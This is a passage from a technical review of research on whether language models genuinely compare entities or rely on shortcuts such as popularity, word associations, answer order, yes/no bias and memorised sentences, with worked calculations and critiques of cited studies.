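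To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An entity gets a high strength if it often wins, especially against strong opponents. The researchers then compared each ranking with the ranking by mention count.

| Measure of popularity | Correlation with exposure, all entities | Least-mentioned entities | Most-mentioned entities |
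|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, ratings | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations for all entities are high in large part because of the choice of sample. From 5,000 entities of each type, the researchers kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. A judge who could tell the obscure group from the famous group, but ranked the entities within each group at random, would still produce a ranking with a correlation of about 0.75 with exposure, because the difference between the two halves of a ranking accounts for three quarters of the variation in rank. The correlations within each group are much lower, and they are a better guide to how finely the models distinguish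 degrees of exposure.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. Their correlations don't quite establish this, because none of them compares the judgments with page views. But in both the obscure and the famous group, the models' pairwise choices matched the mention counts more closely than page views matched those counts. This makes it plausible that the models' judgments of popularity come largely from training text.

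For popularity, choosing between pairs gave a better ranking than rating entities one at a time. Lehmann and colleagues found the opposite for measurable attributes, where a model's separate numbers were more accurate than its comparisons. But the two popularity methods used different amounts of data, since each entity's place in the pairwise ranking rests on choices against hundreds of others, and its rating on only three replies. Training text also states the lengths of rivers but contains no standard score for popularity. The opposite results therefore may not mean that fame is easier to use in a comparison and length is easier to state.

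These questions were all about popularity rather than size, length or age. The results show that a model can rank entities roughly by exposure when asked about fame, but not that it does so when asked about length. A more direct test would ask an OLMo model which of two rivers is longer and check whether it makes more mistakes when the shorter one has more mentions in its training text.

### Popular wrong answers

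*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* comes closer to such a test, because its questions are about facts rather than fame. The researchers took 12,210 questions from four existing collections and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 20 wrong answers to each. They built several four-option versions of every question, which differed in how the three wrong answers were chosen. The baseline version used wrong answers picked at random. The "popular trap" used the available wrong answers with the most Wikipedia page views, all of which had more views than the right answer. A reverse version used wrong answers with fewer views than the right one.

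The design has good controls. The question and the right answer stay the same, and the position of the right answer is random. GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers only slightly more plausible than obscure ones (the correlation between popularity and plausibility was below 0.24). The researchers also measured the probability each model assigns to a name without any question. This correlated with page views at 0.70 on average across the 22 open models, and at 0.85 in the largest Qwen2.5 model, so page views seem to capture at least part of what makes a name familiar to a model.

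The headline results are much weaker than they appear, because every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the correct answer. The correlation between the popularity of a model's choice and its correctness was about −0.88. On questions that five of the models had answered correctly without seeing any options, 99.8 per cent of their errors in the trap version went to an option more popular than the correct answer. A model that chose its wrong answers at random would produce nearly the same figures. The finding that the bias doesn't diminish as models grow relies on the same correlation, so it also tells us little.

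Accuracy is a fairer measure. If fame makes models more likely to choose an answer, accuracy should be lowest in the popular trap and highest in the reverse version. Across the 22 models, average accuracy was 42.5 per cent in the baseline, 43.8 per cent in the trap and 43.3 per cent in the reverse version. The study suggests that some very famous wrong answers are so irrelevant to the question that they are easy to rule out. Fame might therefore make models more likely to choose these answers while irrelevance makes them less likely to, leaving accuracy about the same. The reverse version is also a weaker test because the researchers used the baseline options whenever they could not find enough obscure wrong answers.

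They also argue that fame caused many of the errors. About 29 per cent of the wrong answers in the trap became right in the reverse version, so the model evidently had some relevant knowledge. But average accuracy is nearly identical in the two versions, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong. Changing the wrong options seems to change answers in both directions.

How often a model chose one of the two most popular options is also hard to interpret. On one set of questions in the trap version, Falcon-7B chose the right answer 27.4 per cent of the time and, by the study's count, one of the two most popular options 70.3 per cent of the time. That leaves only 2.3 per cent for the third wrong answer. It would be strange for a model with almost chance-level accuracy to choose the least popular option, which is the right answer, more than a quarter of the time but almost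 never choose the third most popular. The measure may be treating options with similar popularity as ties.

Two other results support a real but modest effect. With one very popular wrong answer and two moderately popular ones, the open models' average accuracy fell to 40.1 per cent, 2.4 points below the baseline. The effects were larger in commercial models, which answered 874 of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1 per cent in the baseline, 58.7 per cent in the trap and 67.3 per cent in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8, 55.4 and 64.6 per cent. These changes are in the direction that would be expected from a fame shortcut, and drops of 6 or 7 points are unlikely to be chance. It is puzzling that the stronger models show the pattern more clearly than the open ones.

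The study also proposes a correction that treats a model's probability for each option as a product of two parts,

$$p_i \propto \pi_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\pi_i$ depends on the option's popularity and $\phi_i$ on everything else. On a logarithmic scale, this is the same idea as adding a term for fame to a term for length. Reducing the probability of popular options raised accuracy in the trap from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. That doesn't show that popularity had caused the errors, because a program that always picked the least popular option would get every one of those questions right.

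### Associated words

Word association is another cue that comes with a name. Lehmann and colleagues take their embeddings from a public set called ConceptNet Numberbatch, and the score for an entity is

$$\text{score}(e) = \cos(\mathbf{e},\, \mathbf{v}^{+} - \mathbf{v}^{-}) = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{v}^{+}-\mathbf{v}^{-})}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}^{+}-\mathbf{v}^{-}\rVert}$$

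Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the entity's embedding, $\mathbf{v}^{+}$ is the average embedding of five words that suggest high values, and $\mathbf{v}^{-}$ is the average embedding of five words that suggest low values.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the "long" words average (0.8, 0.2) and the "short" words (0.2, 0.6), so the difference is (0.6, −0.4). A river at (0.9, 0.3) scores about 0.61, and one at (0.4, 0.7) scores about −0.07. The cue ranks the first river as longer, although the calculation uses neither river's length.

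The word lists show how loosely such a cue can be related to the attribute. For rivers, the high-value words include "deep" and "big", which don't mean long. For universities they include "prestigious", and for countries "powerful". The lists for people's birth years contrast "recent" and "modern" with "ancient" and "historic", so a twentieth-century scholar of ancient Rome might well be mistaken for someone born much earlier.

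The score is usually a worse guide to the truth than fame. It points to the larger country 68 per cent of the time and the larger city 61 per cent, but to the longer river only 54 per cent and the larger stadium 51 per cent. Mount Scenery, an 887 m volcano in the Caribbean, scores higher than Half Dome in California, which is 2,693 m high. The jalapeño scores higher than Pepper X, which is about 150 times as hot, perhaps because people write about the heat of jalapeños more often.

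The cue had only a small effect on models' answers, perhaps because Numberbatch is a poor match for the models' training text. Earlier work, including Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), which Lehmann and colleagues cite, showed that how often words appear together can mislead models about facts. A model might name a country's largest city as its capital because the two names often appear together. Comparative questions are harder to study because the misleading word, such as "longest", need not appear in the answer.

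The word score and an attribute direction inside a model both project an entity's list of numbers onto a line. Researchers choose the line for the word score using words such as "longest" and fit the attribute direction to known lengths, but the two lines could be partly aligned. A model may well learn that the Yangtze is long from sentences that call it the longest river in Asia. To show that the model has a scale of length and not just a loose association, a researcher would need to find that it correctly ranks rivers with similar word scores but different lengths.

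### Clues in the name itself

Some names contain a hint about size or age. The Great Ouse in England is longer than the Little Ouse, as you would guess from their names. But such hints can also mislead. New College, Oxford, dates from 1379, more than 500 years before Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford, opened.

The sound of a name might be a subtler hint about size. People tend to match the vowel in "mil" with small things and the vowel in "mal" with large ones. Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, tested whether models that accept both images and text do the same. They generated 25 pictures of tiny things and 25 of huge ones, then asked the models which of two made-up names suited each picture. The two names differed only in the vowel, such as Zil and Zal. They presented each pair in both orders and compared the models' choices with the majority choice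 of ten people.

GPT-4 agreed with people most often, more than 90 per cent of the time for the pairs Zil and Zal and Weel and Waal. Results for the other models were mixed, and among three sizes of the open model LLaVA, the middle one usually did best. Agreement rose substantially when the prompt explained that the task was about a link between sound and size. So a model may be able to apply the pattern when a prompt describes it but use it much less otherwise.

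This is weak evidence for a shortcut in comparative questions. The models saw how big a thing was and chose a name for it, whereas in a comparative question they are given the names and have to judge the size. The names were also made up, so the models had no facts about them to outweigh the sound. For real rivers, the sound of the name would often be misleading. The vowels in "Mississippi" suggest something small and those in "Aare" something large, but the Aare, in Switzerland, is less than 300 km long.

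First names are a more promising cue to age, because fashions in names change. An American called Mildred is probably older than one called Madison. A researcher could ask a model which of two invented people is older, giving it only their first names, then ask again with the names in reverse order. Since the model would have no biography to draw on, a steady preference for Mildred would have to come from the name. It would be harder to decide whether that preference is a shortcut, because the model might do more than associate "Mildred" with "old". If it estimates a birth year from each name and compares the two, it is making a genuine comparison, even if the estimates are poor.

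## How much do the order of mention and the wording of the question decide?

Order bias depends on a name's position in the question, while a clue in a name stays with that name when the order changes. Two similar biases depend on the form of the reply. If the question lists "A. Rhine, B. Irtysh" and asks for a letter, the model may favour the letter A. If the question is "Is the Rhine longer than the Irtysh?", the model may favour "yes" over "no", or the reverse.

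### Telling the three biases apart

Swapping the names reveals order bias but doesn't always distinguish it from the other two. If one model knows nothing about rivers and always says "yes", and another knows nothing about them and assumes the first river named is longer, both will answer "yes" to "Is river A longer than river B?" and "yes" again when the names are swapped.

| Question | Always says "yes" | Takes the first river to be longer |
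|---|---|---|
| Is the Rhine longer than the Irtysh? | yes | yes |
| Is the Irtysh longer than the Rhine? | yes | yes |
| Is the Rhine shorter than the Irtysh? | yes | no |
| Is the Irtysh shorter than the Rhine? | yes | no |

Two models may both name the first river when asked "Which river is longer?" but differ when asked which is shorter. The one in the habit of naming the first option will name it again, while the one that takes the first river to be longer will name the second.

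A model that favors option A may prefer the letter A or the first position, and a researcher can only tell which by printing option B above option A. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) always put A first, and the latter acknowledges that its method can't separate the two biases. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the letter mattered more than the position in experiments published in 2024 that moved the letters around.

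Labeling answer options with letters may also reduce order bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing quiz questions put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. Tests with lettered options are therefore an imperfect guide to comparative questions that a model answers with a name.

### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of pairs when the longer river is mentioned first, but only 50 per cent when it is mentioned second. The model favours the first river, but its answers also reflect some information about length, because it names the first river more often when that river is longer.

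Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study choices between two responses, puts a number on each of these. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models with the standard formulas

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

For the river questions, $H$ is how often the model names the first river when the first is longer, and $F$ is how often it names the first river when the second is longer. The function $z$ converts each of these shares into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two situations apart. The criterion $c$ measures its bias towards the first or second river, and is negative if it favours the first.

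Here $H$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.5, so $z(H)$ is 1.28 and $z(F)$ is 0. That makes $d'$ 1.28 and $c$ −0.64. We can picture the evidence as favouring the longer river by 0.64 on average, with a spread of 1, and coming first as adding another 0.64. If the model had the same sensitivity but no lean towards the river mentioned first, it would be right about 74 per cent of the time in either order.

The average over both orders is 70 per cent, which other models could reach quite differently.

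| Model | Longer river first | Longer river second | Average | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the first | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| No lean | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Leans to the second | 50% | 90% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

The average doesn't show the lean or how many answers depend on it. If the evidence about each pair stays the same when the names swap places, the first model is right about half the pairs in both orders, wrong about a tenth in both, and right in only one order about the other 40 per cent. The model with no lean could be right about the same 70 per cent of pairs in both orders. A model that always chooses the first option averages 50 per cent, the same as one that guesses. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests models that compare recordings, therefore also reports the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders.

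A lean towards one response can't explain an average well below 50 per cent because, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, it moves only the criterion and can't make sensitivity negative. If a model averages 30 per cent on conflict pairs over both orders, some of its evidence favours the wrong answer, and fame is the most likely source. Fame counts as evidence in this calculation, so a model that always picks the better-known river can still have a high $d'$ and no lean.

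### How large is the order bias?

Much of the early concern was about models acting as judges. Lehmann and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2024), in which Wang and colleagues found that a judge's verdict depended on the order of the candidates. The effect could be very large in older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 sets of choices between two texts by models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models chose the first text between 11 and 92 per cent of the time, and in the median set, order decided 40 per cent of the items.

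On comparative questions, order was the strongest cue that Lehmann and colleagues measured, but wording mattered too. Models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller entity than for the larger, though the difference was negligible in Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that some models tend to pick the larger or better-known entity whatever the question asks. Chemical elements can help test this, because the better-known element usually has the lower atomic number. A model that favors familiar names should therefore be more accurate when asked which element has the *lower* number.

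For newer models, the evidence comes from related tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* put the right answer in each of the four answer positions across a large set of exam questions and measured the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
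| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The study's conclusion that the bias shrinks as models get larger holds when the smallest model is compared with the rest. But for direct answers, DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B.

When models choose between two options, the effect of order varies by model and task. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders presented in random order, so an unbiased model should pick the first about half the time. Twelve of the 15 models picked it 45 to 58 per cent of the time, while Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 picked the second 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no order bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. But in *Tampered ML* (2026),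 where models had to tell an original research design from a copy with a planted flaw, they often chose correctly in only one order, usually when the original came first. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most visibly affected. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92 per cent of the time, so it could evidently find the flaw and still choose wrongly when the order was swapped.

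These results may be less contradictory than they look. A bias toward one option changes the answer only if the evidence for the other option is weaker than the bias. It would therefore hardly show on easy items but could show on hard ones, such as spotting a subtle flaw in a research design. A current model might show no order bias for the Yangtze and the Vilyuy but a clear one for two obscure rivers of similar length.

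### Where the lean comes from

*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the car when the sum was $1,000 and the money when it was $10,000. But a small fixed bias towards A, added to the evidence, would also produce this pattern, because it would decide only the close cases.

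A model's lean toward one letter or position may have several causes. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* mentions two common suggestions, that a letter such as A may be more frequent in text and that the last option may benefit from being the most recent. The architecture also treats the two positions differently, since the hidden state at the first name can't reflect the second. Examples in the prompt can also contribute if some letters are correct more often than others.

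How the order of mention affects the answer depends on the question as well as the model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated a verdict freely, but towards the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes/no format. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on pairs of items in both orders. About 9 per cent of its choices flipped in each of two studies, with a lean towards the second item in one study and almost none in the other.

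### Asking "Is X larger than Y?" both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of yes/no bias on comparative questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions on 29 topics, including birth dates, film lengths, areas and latitudes. The two questions in a pair differ only in the order of the names, so the right answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no". One pair consists of "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and its reverse. The entities are fairly obscure, and their values differ by 5 to 25 per cent of the topic's full range. The researchers had each model reason step by step and collected ten replies per question.

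They counted a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to that kind of question had to be biased towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points overall. And the model had to be less accurate on the version whose correct answer went against that bias.

| Model | Pairs counted | Model | Pairs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
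| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

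The rates understate how often two single answers would contradict each other. A model that says "yes" seven times in ten to both versions of a question is right 70 per cent of the time on one and 30 per cent on the other. The difference is only 40 points, so the pair doesn't count towards the rates. But if each version were asked once, the two answers would contradict each other 58 per cent of the time.

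Unclear questions, by contrast, raise the measured contradiction rates. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49 per cent, but it could account for the nine of the 16 rates that are below 2 per cent. When the team compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude, and longitudes only between places at nearly the same latitude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no contradictory pairs left, while GPT-4o-mini still had 9.06 per cent. I would treat the best models' rates as close to zero and not read much into their ranking. All of these models are at least a year old.

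The lean toward "yes" or "no" varied with the topic and with whether the question asked for more or less, so it was not a general preference for one word. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe could partly predict the lean from the hidden states before any reasoning began. On topics not used to fit the probe, the best one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in "yes" rates, though the researchers tried many layers and positions to find it.

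When a model's answers to a question and its reverse contradict each other, they can't come from one fixed ranking of the entities, but the model may still be able to tell the entities apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked the reverse, it wrongly answered "no" 126 times out of 200. If its other replies were all "yes", $H$ is 0.37 and $F$ is 0.01, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a criterion of 1.33. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards "no", it would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

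A contradiction doesn't rule out genuine comparison either. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording the question might change which facts a model recalls, so the model could compare two values properly each time and still contradict itself. They think a bias towards one answer is more likely, partly because of the reasoning the models wrote. The absence of contradictions proves even less, since a model that always treats the more famous river as the longer one will never contradict itself.

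### Do models prefer "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that models lean towards answering "no" in English, whether that answer means agreeing or disagreeing. He asked five models 3,394 questions about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Braun's counts don't support that conclusion. The two questions have opposite right answers, so a model that favoured neither answer would say "no" in half of the combined 6,788 cases. GPT-4o said "no" in 51 per cent of them. The other four models did so in 35 to 40 per cent, so they leaned towards "yes". Braun's percentages for the "disagree" wording compare "no" with the wrong option from the neutral version of the question.

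Dong and colleagues separate the effect of wording from the effect of evidence more carefully. They asked 16 models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. A model that prefers to answer "no" looks reluctant to use the tool under the first wording and keen under the second, so half the difference between the two evidence thresholds measures that preference. In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference shifted the threshold by 3 to 4 steps on an evidence scale that runs only from −3 to +3. The other 12 models stayed reluctant even after correcting for the preference. Asking about rivers with both "larger" and "smaller" would allow the same calculation.

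### What the remedies do

Randomizing the order removes order bias from a model's overall score but leaves each answer biased. A better method is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities for each entity. The invented model that gave the Irtysh 38 per cent in one order and 82 per cent in the other averages 60 per cent, so its combined answer is "Irtysh". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that this removes order bias by construction. Averaging does not remove a bias toward the more famous entity. If a model returns only text, two conflicting answers leave a tie.

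Averaging over the two orders can also create a comparison that the model never made. Suppose a model uses only the length of the first river mentioned, and favours that river by 1.0 in log-odds when it is the Irtysh and by 0.4 when it is the Rhine. It always picks the first river, which looks like pure order bias. The averaged log-odds correctly favour the Irtysh by 0.3, but the two lengths were compared only in the averaging. Anyone testing for genuine comparison should therefore also report the results for each order separately.

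Calibration means estimating the lean and subtracting it. For the model that scored 90 and 50 per cent, this would give 74 per cent in both orders. But the estimate holds only for similar questions, because the lean changes with topic and format. Changing the model itself has partly worked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reduced but did not eliminate order bias in reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, by removing an internal direction associated with position. Dong and colleagues used further training to shift the criterion of four models, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

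Letting models abstain helps somewhat. When Arcuschin and colleagues allowed "N/A" as an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42 to 4.76 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. If the only cause were having to choose between near-equals, the rates should have dropped much further.

Showing the model a few solved questions first, known as few-shot prompting, does not reliably help. Lehmann and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such examples partly overcame the shortcuts. On the exam questions, five examples more than halved the gap for Qwen3-32B but nearly quadrupled it for Qwen3-1.7B.

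## Are models repeating comparative sentences they were trained on?

A model that used neither fame nor order could still answer a comparative question without comparing anything if its training text contained a similar sentence, such as "The Irtysh is longer than the Rhine".

On a strict version of this account, the model stores a string of words, which helps only when the question contains the same names and the same comparative. On a looser version, the training sentence also helps with paraphrases, such as "Is the Rhine not as long as the Irtysh?" The looser the version, the more it describes a model that has learned a fact about the pair. Using that fact would still be a shortcut, because it doesn't include either river's length and wouldn't help the model compare the Irtysh with the Lena.

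Both versions predict that a model will do well on pairs compared in its training text and no better than chance on the rest, unless some other shortcut helps. The strict version also predicts directional asymmetry, a difference in accuracy between logically equivalent forms of a question. After training on "The Irtysh is longer than the Rhine", a model should do better on "Is the Irtysh longer than the Rhine?" than on "Is the Rhine shorter than the Irtysh?" If its training text instead contains the false sentence "The Rhine is longer than the Irtysh", the model should repeat the mistake, even if it gives the right length for each river when asked separately.

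### Too many pairs to remember

A set of $n$ entities contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 rivers form 499,500 pairs. Writers tend to compare rivers that are famous, close in rank or near each other, and few have had reason to compare, for example, the Mystic River in Massachusetts with the Vilyuy in Siberia.

Suppose a model remembers a correct comparison for a share $c$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Then

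$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

A model that guessed whenever it didn't remember a comparison would have to remember 60 per cent of the pairs to get 80 per cent right, or about 300,000 comparisons for rivers alone. Lehmann and colleagues asked about only some 2,000 of the 499,500 river pairs, and chose them without regard to what people write about. They didn't measure how many of those pairs are compared on the Web, but their assumption that the number is negligible seems safe for rivers.

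This argument is weaker for small sets. The 118 chemical elements make only 6,903 pairs, and the 45 peppers make 990. Countries are a doubtful case, because some websites use a template to generate a comparison page for every pair of countries. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested the OLMo 2 models on which of two countries has the larger area, using a set of countries that makes 23,220 pairs. By the end of its main training stage, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 84.5 per cent of the time. By the formula above, that score would take about 16,000 remembered comparisons.

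The model would need fewer remembered sentences if, instead of guessing when it had none for a pair, it chose the country mentioned more often in the training text. The correlation between a country's mentions and its area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so this choice should be right about 71 per cent of the time. To make up the difference, the model would still need remembered sentences for 46 per cent of the pairs, which is more than 10,000 comparisons. Websites that generate pages from templates could supply that many, but ordinary prose is unlikely to.

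The counting argument applies to pairs drawn at random, but people tend to ask about pairs that others have already written about, such as Everest and K2. If comparative sentences covered only 1 per cent of pairs, but those pairs made up 60 per cent of users' questions, a model that remembered the sentences and guessed on the rest would score 50.5 per cent on random pairs and 80 per cent on users' questions. Benchmarks built from well-known examples can have the same bias, and once a benchmark is online, its questions and answers may enter the training text of later models. Counting therefore rules out memory as a general explanation of how models compare, but memory could still explain many of the correct answers that users see.

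### Looking for the sentences

To test whether models repeat comparative sentences from training, researchers could count those sentences in a public training corpus and check whether models are more accurate on the pairs they compare. No known study has done this. Chan and colleagues came closest by counting how often each entity and each pair of entities appears in OLMo 2's training text, but a document can mention France and Brazil together without comparing their areas. They also tried to predict the models' choices from a "directional pair count". This may be a count of comparative sentences, but the brief definition doesn't make that clear. Three other features predicted the choices best: how often the text mentions each entity, the entities' positions in the question, and their true values.

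In their main experiments, they varied the amount of comparative text directly. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on natural text mixed with sentences that used a single template to state which of two countries has the larger total area. When these sentences made up 0.01 per cent of the text or less, the models never learned the task. They first favoured the country mentioned more often, then settled on choosing by position. At 0.1 per cent, the true areas began to predict the models' choices after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1 per cent, within the first 1,000.

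A model that only repeated sentences from its training data would show the same threshold. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01 per cent of a billion tokens is about 5,000 sentences, too few to cover a quarter of the pairs even once, while 1 per cent is about 500,000. True areas predicted the choices, but they would do so whether the model compared areas or repeated true sentences.

Chan and colleagues therefore trained another model at the 1 per cent level and withheld every sentence about a fifth of the pairs (4,644). The true areas came to predict its choices about as strongly on the withheld pairs as on the others. Memory of particular sentences can't explain this. But the training text still compared each country with about 170 others, far more than most entities are compared with in ordinary text, and the model may have learned from those sentences which countries tend to be larger.

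A corpus study of natural text would be feasible. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched 11 terabytes of OLMo training text using an FM-index, a compressed index of every string in the text. Counting the mentions of 100 entities took 20 minutes instead of 20 hours. A researcher could use such an index to find every sentence that names two rivers and includes "longer than", "shorter than" or a similar phrase. After recording which river each sentence puts first and which comparative word it uses, the researcher could ask the model about those pairs and about pairs that the text never compares.

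Rivers that people compare are better known than most, so a model probably has better information about their lengths. But they are also often close in length, which makes them harder to compare. A test would therefore have to match each pair that people compare with a pair they don't, choosing rivers that are similarly famous, differ in length by a similar amount, and have lengths the model states equally accurately.

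Even with good matching, the result would be a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers could continue training an OLMo model on new comparative sentences about randomly chosen pairs, making some of the sentences false. If its answers changed only for those pairs and the lengths it gave stayed the same, the model would be repeating sentences.

### The reversal curse

The best-known evidence that models store facts in one direction doesn't involve comparisons. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave models further training on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The training set also included other facts in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such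 facts can be reversed.

| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50 per cent is partly due to strict marking, since a reply had to match the description exactly. The zeros are more striking because, after training with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the set, so it had not learned the reverse fact even weakly.

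Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated these relationships in one order or both. The reverse question also starts from an obscure name, which could explain the difference.

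Their tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A. This may change what the model stores about A, but training doesn't require it to change what it stores about B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training on forward facts alone leaves the weights that would lead from B back to A at zero, so the right answer gets no advantage over the wrong ones. GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the problem lies in what training stores rather than in an inability to reverse a sentence.

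Later work found that the curse depends on the training method. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) included comparisons in its tests, using 100 statements about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The statements came from a dataset built for *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025). Forty per cent of the training statements came with their reverses. For the rest, the model had to complete the reverse, naming "femp" when given "glon" and the opposite relation.

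Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, scored close to zero after ordinary next-token training. BERT-Large, which is trained to fill in hidden words and can use the words on both sides of a gap, scored 60.2 per cent. A version of Gemma trained to fill in hidden words scored 16.7 per cent. The scores of both BERT-Large and this version of Gemma fell to zero if the training never hid the first name, so the models learned to get from "glon" to "femp" only when training made them predict "femp". Even in the successful models, a statement and its reverse produced very different internal activity. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

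Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how practice at filling gaps can help. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden words, not necessarily from left to right. In a one-layer version, the support that a word B at position $j$ gives to the answer A at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

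where $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored link from B to A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that the model puts on position $j$. Hiding A in "A is B" and making the model recover it strengthens $Y_{A,B}$. The reverse question, "B is …", draws on the same stored link, with only $\alpha$ changing. Ordinary next-token training on "A is B" never asks for A given B, so it doesn't strengthen that link.

### Why a comparison is a different inference

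Completing a sentence about glon is harder than answering a comparative question, because the model has to produce "femp" itself. "Which is more dangerous, femp or glon?" supplies both names, so a link from "femp" to "glon" might be enough to answer it, even without a link in the other direction. The completion test would also be unfair for real rivers. "The Rhine is shorter than …" has hundreds of correct endings, so a model that fails to say "the Irtysh" has not made a mistake.

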